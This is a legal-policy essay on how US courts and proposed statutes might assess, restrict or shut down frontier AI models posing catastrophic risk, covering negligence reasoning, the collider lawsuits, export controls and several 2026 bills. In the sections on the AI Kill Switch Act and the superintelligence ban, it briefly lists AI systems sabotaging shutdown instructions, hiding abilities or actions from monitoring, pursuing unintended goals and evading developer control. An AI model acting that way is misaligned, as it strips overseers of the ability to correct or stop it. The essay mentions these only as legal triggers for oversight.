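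One possible rule under uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, considers it a terrible rule for regulation in general because it is likely to leave people worse off. He finds it attractive when nobody can assign probabilities, or when very bad outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest. He also accepts it when cost-benefit analysis would support the precaution anyway.

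A developer would object that forbidding a model also has a worst case. The next natural pandemic might kill a billion people because nobody had the model that could have designed a vaccine in time. If both options could end in disaster, maximin gives the court no clear answer.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, only to realistic threats and only when the chooser cares little about what the precaution gives up. A complete ban on a frontier model fails the second condition, because people care a great deal about new medicines and cheaper work. A filter that blocks questions about enhancing viruses meets it if hardly anyone needs the answers for legitimate work. Maximin is therefore a better argument for requiring a safeguard that gives up little than for blocking a release.

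*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends buying an option against irreversible harm, which means making a sacrifice now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A developer loses that ability by publishing a model's weights but keeps it by offering the model only through its own servers.

Suppose that keeping a model on the developer's servers for a year before publishing its weights would cost the public $200 million in lost benefits. Suppose also that, during that year, researchers have a 5 percent chance of finding, before any attacker does, a flaw that would cause $10 billion of expected harm if the weights were public. The developer could fix the flaw in the hosted version. Waiting would therefore prevent an expected $500 million of harm (5 percent of $10 billion), which is more than the $200 million it would cost.

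Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since patients may die waiting for a treatment. The calculation can include those deaths, but a court that counts irreversible harms on only one side will always favor that side. The 5 percent figure is also a guess, but it is easier to estimate than the chance of human extinction because developers have some record of how often outsiders find serious flaws in released models.

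### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

American judges have already faced a claim that a machine might destroy the world. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They alleged that its collisions might produce a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or strangelets or magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that could start a runaway reaction. CERN, which built the collider, had published a safety review that found no basis for concern.

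In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii decided a case about the Large Hadron Collider without evaluating the physics. The plaintiffs had relied on a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. The United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than a tenth of its cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The court held that this involvement did not make the collider a major federal action, so it had no jurisdiction. The judge accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but said that Congress had not passed this law to bring that debate into federal court.

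The plaintiffs lost again on appeal, for different reasons. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an actual or threatened injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm", when the law required a credible threat. CERN controlled the collider and was not properly before the court, so an order against the American government would not have stopped it. When the court ruled, CERN had already been colliding protons at high energy for almost five months.

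Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came slightly closer to the merits when it rejected a similar complaint in February 2010. It held that the complainant had to explain coherently how the collider might cause the feared harm, even if that harm was as great as the destruction of the Earth.

Lawsuits about large, shared dangers still fail for lack of standing. According to ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit in June affirmed the dismissal of a suit by 22 young people against three of the president's energy orders. The trial court had dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs lacked standing and the court could not give them an effective remedy.

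A state attorney general who enforced an AI statute in state court would avoid most of these obstacles, because federal standing rules do not bind state courts and the defendant would be the company that controls the model. But the developer's lawyers would still call the risk a "speculative fear", and the German court's requirement seems fair in any legal system. A state should have to explain how a particular model could cause a catastrophe, ideally with tests that show the model performing some of the steps.

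### Judging the scientists when nobody can judge the science

No court has published an opinion on whether the collider was safe enough, so Johnson worked out how a court might have decided. He began with a version of the test for an early injunction, used by some courts, that requires a plaintiff to raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tips sharply in his favor. The loss of the planet outweighs any delay to physics, so the balance always favors the plaintiff and the case depends only on whether the questions are serious. The Supreme Court had made such injunctions harder to get in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) by requiring plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible.

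Judges normally rely on experts for scientific questions, and under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* they must exclude unreliable expert testimony. Johnson shows how badly this screening works in the collider case. Judges consider whether a theory can be tested, but the test was the experiment that the plaintiffs wanted to stop. They also consider whether the scientific community accepts the theory, but the careers of that community's members depended on the collider.

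Evidence about AI is better in one respect, because researchers can test a model for dangerous skills without causing a disaster. But conflicts of interest are at least as bad, since many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them.

Johnson's solution is for judges to examine the people who made the safety assessment, because courts are good at judging human behavior and bad at particle physics. He suggests four lines of inquiry:

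- whether the theory behind the assurance is too new or changes too quickly to rely on;
- whether the work may contain ordinary mistakes in data, calculation or software;
- whether groupthink or wishful thinking affected the people who did it;
- whether they had money, careers or reputations at stake.

CERN did poorly on the first of these. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators would not be powerful enough to create black holes, but two years later new theories suggested that CERN's collider might create them. The physicists then said that any black holes would evaporate. A respected theorist questioned this in 2004, and CERN stopped relying on it. By 2008 the safety argument depended partly on astronomers' observations of eight white dwarf stars.

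For the second line of inquiry, Johnson uses an argument by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer's safety analysis puts the yearly chance of extinction at one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the true figure is one in 10,000. That possibility alone adds one in a million to the yearly risk, which is 1,000 times the developer's estimate. In the earlier example, the expected loss rises from $116 million to $116 billion, so the $1 billion safeguard becomes compulsory.

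One percent is a plausible estimate of the chance of a mistake. One study that Ord and his colleagues cite found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results it checked in two leading journals. The one-in-10,000 figure is harder to defend because it is an estimate of how dangerous the model would be if the experts had misunderstood it.

Johnson thought his preliminary review looked unpromising for CERN, but he took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. A weakness of his method is that it measures how far to trust an assurance, so a judge who distrusts the assurance still does not know how dangerous the machine is. The method would also count against almost any new science, because young theories change quickly and the people who understand them usually work in the field.

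Emails, meeting notes and testimony can help a court compare one developer with another by showing whether managers shortened a test to meet a launch date, overruled the staff who ran it or paid bonuses for releasing on time. A judge can assess this evidence without understanding how a neural network works.

### What evidence would the court have?

The best technical evidence would come from model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack. A court would need tests with the safeguards off, which show how much harm the model could do if misused, and tests with them on, which give some indication of the remaining risk. Outsiders can repeat an evaluation if they have access to the same version of the model.

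Evaluations are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. It takes 3,000 attempts without a success to be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed. For a threshold of one in a billion, it takes three billion attempts, more than any laboratory could check.

The developer's safety framework would probably matter even under a statute that did not require one. If the framework lists biological weapons as a danger and describes the capability that would trigger extra safeguards, the developer can hardly claim that a biological attack was unforeseeable. Breaking a commitment in the framework is also evidence of carelessness, though not always strong evidence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), one audience member fell on another in a darkened aisle. New York's highest court refused to treat the opera house's breach of its own rules as negligence because the rules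 required more than reasonable care. A developer could use that decision to avoid liability for missing a target that its competitors had never set.

Industry custom can help either side. A developer that skips a test all its competitors run will struggle to explain why. Following common practice is a respectable defense, but not a complete one. It failed in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the owners' tugs lacked working radios. Hand, who also wrote that opinion, said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

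The tug owners could have bought a radio cheaply. Weil (2024) argues in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that there may be no equivalent precaution for frontier AI, because nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe. A developer could adopt every recognised best practice and still release a dangerous model, and the state would struggle to prove fault if nobody had yet thought of a better method.

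Weil sees this as another reason to prefer strict liability. But under a ban on unreasonable risk, the attorney general has a simpler answer, that the developer could have waited. Negligence cases usually concern how carefully someone did something, and judges seldom rule that a careful person should not have done it at all. A statute that forbids release would require judges to consider whether the developer should have released the model at all.

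Developers' own findings may be the most persuasive evidence, because a company cannot easily dismiss its own scientists. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of that framework had two levels, High and Critical, and covered harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A court can normally admit a company's statements as evidence against it, so a state could use the rating to show that OpenAI foresaw very severe harm.

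The classification would not show that releasing the model was unreasonable. It describes what the model can do, and OpenAI would reply with evidence about its filters, monitoring and limits on who may use the most dangerous functions. The dispute would then be about the risk that remains with those protections in place. If they were weak, the classification would make the case against OpenAI much stronger, because a reasonable company takes more care with a tool it knows is dangerous.

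A finding that a model falls below a risk threshold can help the company's defense, but it doesn't settle the question. Anthropic, for example, assesses its models, including Claude Opus 5.5, for the help they could give with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic chose the threshold for those assessments, and a judge might find the risk unreasonable even in a model well below it.

If a developer adds a new filter the week after an attack, federal evidence rules, and similar ones in California, generally bar a state suing the developer from using the filter as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix their products. The state may still use the filter to rebut a claim that no such filter was feasible.

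### Do a model's benefits count?

A judge could decide that the statute concerns only risk, which is one way to read the older safety laws, and so disregard the model's benefits. If the judge instead weighs risk against cost, the decision depends partly on whose costs count.

Perry (2024) argues that the usual negligence test leaves out benefits that a precaution takes away from third parties. He imagines a bus full of medical staff on their way to a hospital. Slowing down costs $50 and saves pedestrians an expected $500, so the traditional test requires it. But the delay also deprives patients of $480 worth of care. This brings the true cost to $530, which is more than the $500 saved, so society would be better off if the driver did not slow down.

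The stakes are larger for AI. Suppose that a three-month delay for more testing would cost a developer $60 million in profit and its customers $400 million in lost benefits, and would prevent $128 million of expected harm. A court would require the delay if it counted only the developer's cost, but not if it also counted the customers' losses.

The developer could cite some authority for counting the model's benefits. Under the older Restatement (Second), courts were to weigh the risk against the social value of the conduct, and the judges in the swimming pool slide case considered how much less useful a safer product would be. There is also a policy argument, since a court that ignored benefits would forbid a cancer drug as readily as a toy with the same side effects.

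It seems unfair to let people who profit from a model accept a danger on behalf of people who never use it. A court might reasonably demand better proof of benefits than of risks, because the developer has the sales figures and a reason to exaggerate the benefits. It should also count only the benefits that the public would lose if the model were stopped. If last year's model does 95 percent of the same work, users would lose the remaining 5 percent.

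### "Somebody else would release it anyway"

Under the first text of the RAISE Act, a developer could have argued that another capable model adds little danger when competitors already sell such models. Developers would probably make the same argument under any ban on unreasonable risk.

A developer's argument that its model adds little risk has some force where an equally capable and equally unprotected model is already on sale, since attackers could use that one instead. But the developer should have to prove that they would. Suppose four models each have an independent 1 percent chance a year of enabling an attack, because each has its own hidden flaws. The chance of at least one attack in a year is 3.9 percent. A fifth such model raises it to 4.9 percent, adding nearly as much danger as it would with no competitors.

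A prediction that a competitor will soon release something similar deserves less weight. Even if the prediction is right, an early release adds months of danger that hospitals and power companies could have used to improve their defenses. The competitor may also be waiting to see what happens to the first company that releases such a model.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar excuse in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The federal government had argued that limiting emissions from American cars would be pointless because China and India would emit more. The court replied that a reduction at home would slow the growth of global emissions whatever happened elsewhere. That case was about standing, not reasonableness, and each added source of greenhouse gases increases the harm, which may not be true of each added source of help for a terrorist. But the same logic applies to five models with separate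 flaws.

The defense that competitors would cause the same harm anyway also weakens the developer's case on benefits. Suppose a model brings $1 billion of benefits a year and causes $2 billion of expected harm. If competitors would cause 99 percent of that harm anyway, the model's release adds only $20 million of harm. But if they would also supply 99 percent of the benefits, the release adds only $10 million of benefits, and the harm is still twice the benefit. The argument helps the developer only if attackers would switch to a competitor more readily than ordinary customers would.

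Some companies have written a version of this defense into their own rules. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A court could accept such a clause as a sensible response to changed circumstances. But if every developer adopted one, a single careless release could lower the whole industry's standard of care. A judge who followed *The T.J. Hooper* would not have to accept that lower standard.

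### A developer that did not look

Every dangerous result that a developer records may become evidence against it. A developer that runs no tests has no test results to hand over, and if the state has the burden of proof, the missing evidence helps the developer.

Negligence law already provides a partial answer, because courts judge defendants by what they should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the makers of asbestos insulation had never tested whether it harmed the workers who installed it. The Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it as thoroughly as its dangers warrant. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that no expert would have thought to test whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, since its competitors publish the results of such tests.

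A court can apply the Hand formula to the decision to run an evaluation. Suppose that an evaluation costs $5 million and has a 2 percent chance of revealing a flaw that would cause $1 billion of expected harm. The developer could fix the flaw for $100 million, a net saving of $900 million. The evaluation is therefore worth 2 percent of $900 million, or $18 million. Because this exceeds the $5 million cost, a developer that skips the evaluation is negligent even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

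Under a ban on unreasonable risk, the state must show that the model is dangerous. Proving that the developer should have run a test is not enough, because it does not establish what the test would have found. The state might fill that gap by asking the court to order the missing evaluation. When a party destroys evidence, a court may let the jury assume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party, but this rule does not normally cover evidence that nobody created.

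A legislature could require courts to presume that a model has a dangerous capability if its developer skipped a test for it that competitors ordinarily run, unless the developer proves otherwise. The presumption would have to cover only tests that existed when the model was released; otherwise, developers could never be sure they had done enough. A developer that skipped the test would be in a worse position than one that ran it and got a bad result, since the latter could at least show the court which safeguards it added.

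## Who can stop a dangerous system, and on what proof?

A court may need months to decide whether a model's risk is unreasonable, and the model may remain on sale meanwhile. Members of Congress have therefore proposed faster ways to stop a dangerous model. The federal government already has a fast method, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Export controls and the June 2026 suspension

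On 12 June, Anthropic cut off access to two of its models because of restrictions under US export control law, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, their hacking abilities were so advanced that the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against the models. Lieu was promoting his own shutdown bill, so he had a reason to stress the awkwardness. The government's order does not appear to be public, so its exact legal basis and the government's stated reasons are uncertain.

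The most likely legal basis for stopping a system is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the US Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. A developer that cannot tell which of its customers are foreign nationals may have to cut off all of them. It is debatable whether a customer receives an export by only sending questions to a model on the company's servers, because the model's weights stay there.

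The Commerce Department can use this power quickly, and it does not have to show that a catastrophe is likely. The 2018 act also exempts the department's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a company would be largely limited to arguing that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

But the power depends on who receives the technology, so it would not obviously stop a company from letting its American staff use a dangerous model. Export rules also generally exclude software that its owner has already published, so they are poorly suited to open models. The June suspension shows that the government can get a model withdrawn within days. No court appears to have ruled on that suspension, and it does not settle whether the government may lawfully do the same whenever a model is dangerous.

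### The FRONTIER Act lets the developer decide

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The House referred it to two committees. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

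As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private firm licensed by the Department of Commerce. The firm would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

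The FRONTIER test is looser than the Hand formula in one respect, because it compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits a year and causes $4 billion of expected harm, and a $100 million safeguard would cut the harm to $1 billion. A developer that left out the safeguard would be negligent under the Hand formula, but its model would still pass the FRONTIER test.

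A model that failed the test could also stay on the market. The bill leaves the decision to deploy a model to its developer, whose safety framework must explain how it makes that decision. The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to reply with its plans for addressing them, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether those plans were enough. A developer that refused access or lied in its reply could owe $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for having an unacceptable model. Commerce might partly fill this gap when it writes the minimum requirements for frameworks.

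One objection is that developers would judge their own costs and benefits. Suppose a model would produce $10 billion in benefits and $15 billion in expected harm each year. If its developer keeps $2 billion of the benefits and could pay for only 1 percent of the harm, releasing the model has an expected annual loss of $5 billion for the public and an expected gain of $1.85 billion for the developer. Even an honest company in that position may be too optimistic about its product's effect on the world.

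Verifiers are the bill's answer to this objection. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects competition to reward them for good work, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for incompetence. But a developer may well want a lenient one. Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied this problem among factories in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

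Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their verifiers. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unacceptable. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

King also points out that the bill counts a developer as "very large" only if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A company that spent $30 billion before selling anything would not need a verifier. Commerce could raise the bill's compute threshold as technology changed but could not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute.

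### Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary

The FRONTIER Act would let the government overrule a developer only when a frontier model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Normally the Secretary would first have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and Commerce would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A provisional order could last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

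To extend the model's suspension, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years, and a company could owe $10 million a day.

Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A federal court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The June suspension lasted 18 days. A provisional order of that length would have ended before any court could examine the evidence. Commerce would not have had to publish the order, though congressional committees would have received a copy within three days.

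At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal contracting rules, which use it as the standard for suspending companies suspected of wrongdoing, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. If a court applied the same meaning to the bill, Commerce could suspend a model without showing that the danger was more likely than not.

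An order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The emergency power would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. So a future administration could not repeat the June suspension for that reason, but it might still use export law if it said its purpose was to keep technology from a foreign rival.

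### Shutting a system down after an incident

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, and it too was still in a House committee in early December 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order through the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to an incident that had already occurred.

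Four kinds of incident would count:

- the system sabotages an instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Only the second requires anyone to get hurt, so officials could act on some warning signs before a catastrophe. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the trouble with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but a dangerous ability does not count as an incident under this text, so hacking ability alone would not have allowed a shutdown order. Lieu has also said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website.

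Once an incident has happened, the bill lets the government act faster and with more freedom than the FRONTIER Act does. It does not specify how much evidence the Secretary needs or when an order expires. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

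### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October, would leave the decision to shut down a model to a judge of the federal district court in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the Commerce Department could not shut a model down by itself, even if it found an imminent risk. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model at all.

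Under Anthropic's proposed bill, Commerce would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The disaster would have to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

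Anthropic lost access to the market for nearly three weeks in June without a judge's approval, so it has an obvious interest in requiring such approval. That does not make the idea wrong, because a judge protects companies from officials who act on a hunch or for political reasons, and the public from officials who exaggerate a danger to favor a competitor.

Going to court doesn't have to be slow either. Under ordinary federal procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order the day the government asks for it, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. Commerce would have a harder time persuading someone outside the government that a disaster was imminent. In early November the proposal was still a private draft, according to Baker Botts, and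 no member of Congress appears to have introduced it since.

### Conditions on release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system unless its developer took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

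The bill would let the government keep a model off the market if its developer had not taken part in the required tests, without having to show that the model was dangerous. The model would not have to pass those tests, so a developer could apparently release it even if they revealed that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. A court might also have to decide whether a developer "participates" while its test is still under way. If it does not, slow testing would work like a ban. The bill has apparently not left its Senate committee.

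Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, negotiated a bill that would combine a duty of care with a power to block releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

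The two parts could conflict, because a developer might meet its duty of care by taking every sensible precaution and still have a model too dangerous to release. The senators would need to say whether the government could block it. In early September they hoped to introduce the bill within days, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), but the talks stalled and they were still drafting it in mid-October. No text appears to be public.

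### What counts as imminent?

Suppose tests show that a model already on sale can guide beginners through most steps of making a pathogen. Its filters stop most but not all people who try. Nobody knows of a plot. Experts estimate a 2 percent chance each year that someone will use the model to kill more than 50 people, and they cannot say when.

The chance of an attack is about 0.25 percent during the 45 days of a provisional order and about 18 percent over ten years. Whether the risk is "imminent" therefore depends on what must be near in time, and older laws use three different tests for this.

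The ordinary meaning is that the harm itself is about to happen. On that reading, Commerce could not act against this model until it had evidence of an attacker, and by then he might have all the instructions he needed.

The Supreme Court gave "imminent" a second meaning in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about a law on waste that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment". It held that the danger must exist now, although its effects may come later. The model would probably meet this test, since any customer could start using it to work on a pathogen today.

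A third approach compares the danger with the time needed to remove it. Federal mine safety law treats a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can fix it. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, a 1972 pesticide case, the D.C. Circuit asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the year or two that ordinary proceedings would take. If ordinary rules could deal with the model within a year, the chance of an attack before then would be 2 percent, and a judge might well find that too low.

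The answer changes if the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Any later attack would happen before anyone could remove the danger, so under the mine safety approach, the risk could be imminent on the day before publication even if the attack was ten years away.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. Read literally, the definition would cover any model on sale that posed such a chance, even if the disaster itself were far off, and "imminent" would add almost nothing. Commerce would cite that wording. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant the word to add something, especially in a section on emergencies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office repeats the definition without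 resolving the ambiguity. Anthropic's draft has the same ambiguity, although Baker Botts paraphrases its test as a "near-term risk", which favors the developer's reading.

Limiting emergency powers to emergencies makes sense, because an official who acts alone and in a hurry will make mistakes. But the limit is safe only if someone can deal with slower dangers through non-emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act gives no one a non-emergency power to stop a model that fails the Act's test of acceptable risk. If a court took "imminent" to mean that an attack must be near, the developer of the model in the example would decide whether to keep selling it.

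A better rule would let Commerce act when the last good chance to prevent the harm is about to pass. Commerce could then stop a company from publishing dangerous weights without predicting when an attack would happen. If the model stayed on the company's own servers, Commerce would usually have time to demand better filters first.

### Licences, injunctions and missing evidence

A licensing law puts the burden of proof on the developer, while an injunction puts it on the state. Suppose 100 models each have a 20 percent chance, on the available evidence, of exceeding the legal limit on risk. A licensing law that required 95 percent confidence in a model's safety would block all 100, including about 80 that were within the limit. If the state had to prove that a violation was more likely than not, it could not get an injunction against any of them, and about 20 unlawful models would go on sale.

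This result depends as much on the required level of confidence as on which side carries the burden. If the developer only had to show that each model was more likely than not within the limit, it would get licences for all 100. The burden would still matter where nobody had run the tests, because without results the developer could not get a licence and the state could not get an injunction.

The table applies the existing power and the five proposals to the hypothetical model on the developer's own servers.

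| Law or proposal | Who must show what | Could the government stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce decides that the technology needs a licence | Possibly, by restricting foreign access |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce shows adequate evidence of imminent risk | Only if "imminent" covers an attack at an unknown date |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred | Not on the strength of the test results alone |
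| Anthropic's draft | Commerce persuades a judge that the risk is imminent | Only if the judge reads "imminent" broadly |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The developer shows that it took part in testing | Apparently not, once the developer has taken part |
| Senate draft | The developer shows reasonable steps if Commerce asks | Probably, but it depends on the final text |

None of the five proposals is a full licensing law, which would require developers to prove that a model is safe before selling it. American drug law works that way. In 1960, when a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects. She kept replying that the company had not shown the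 drug to be safe, and each reply delayed its sale. By late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to birth defects in thousands of babies. If Kelsey had needed to prove in court that the drug was dangerous, she would probably have lost.

In 1962 Congress ended the automatic approval of new drugs. The new system kept some harmful drugs off the market, but it also delayed useful ones, including some heart medicines that reached American patients years after British patients. An AI licensing law would similarly delay useful models, and a regulator would find the resulting harm hard to measure because the patients a delayed model would have helped would never know it.

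## Can a statute ban dangerous capabilities outright?

A licensing law lets a developer sell any system it can show to be safe enough, while a capability ban forbids anyone to build certain systems, no matter how good their safeguards are or how useful they might be. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to impose such a ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026.

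The bill would permanently forbid "artificial superintelligence". A system qualifies if it outperforms humans cognitively in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide.

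### What changed in three weeks

The sponsors had announced the bill on 3 September with a broader definition. The table compares their first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with their press release on the bill's introduction, as reprinted by the Orlando Advocate.

| | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "Match or exceed" humans | Exceeds humans |
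| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Weaker systems | Included if they "can easily be modified" to reach that level | Not mentioned |
| Ability to cause catastrophe | Disempowering humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

A model that beat human experts in 30 of 100 fields, equalled them in 30 and did worse in 40 would probably have met the first definition, but it would not meet the second. "Undermining" the government was also much vaguer than overthrowing it, since a model that wrote effective propaganda might arguably undermine it.

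The bill announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would also have banned systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands." The later release leaves that ability out of the definition and would have a new federal department supervise its removal.

### The pause, the charters and the penalties

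Stan reports that the bill would also immediately halt development of much weaker systems, those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. At the chip speed and $2 hourly price in the earlier example, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023.

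The pause has no fixed length. Large agencies almost always have vacancies, so a court might have to decide what "fully staffed" means. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or could fill them quickly and issue weak rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill combines a licensing law for advanced AI with an outright ban on superintelligence.

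Reckless violations of the bill would carry up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although making an atomic weapon without authority carries at least 25 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

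Dissolution could deter a developer that damages would not, because the government could impose it before anyone got hurt.

### Which systems of late 2026 might already qualify?

The phrase "human cognitive performance" doesn't specify which humans. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 90 out of 100 kinds of mental work, the average professional at 60 and the best specialist at 15. It exceeds humans at most tasks when compared with the average adult or professional, but not when compared with the best specialist.

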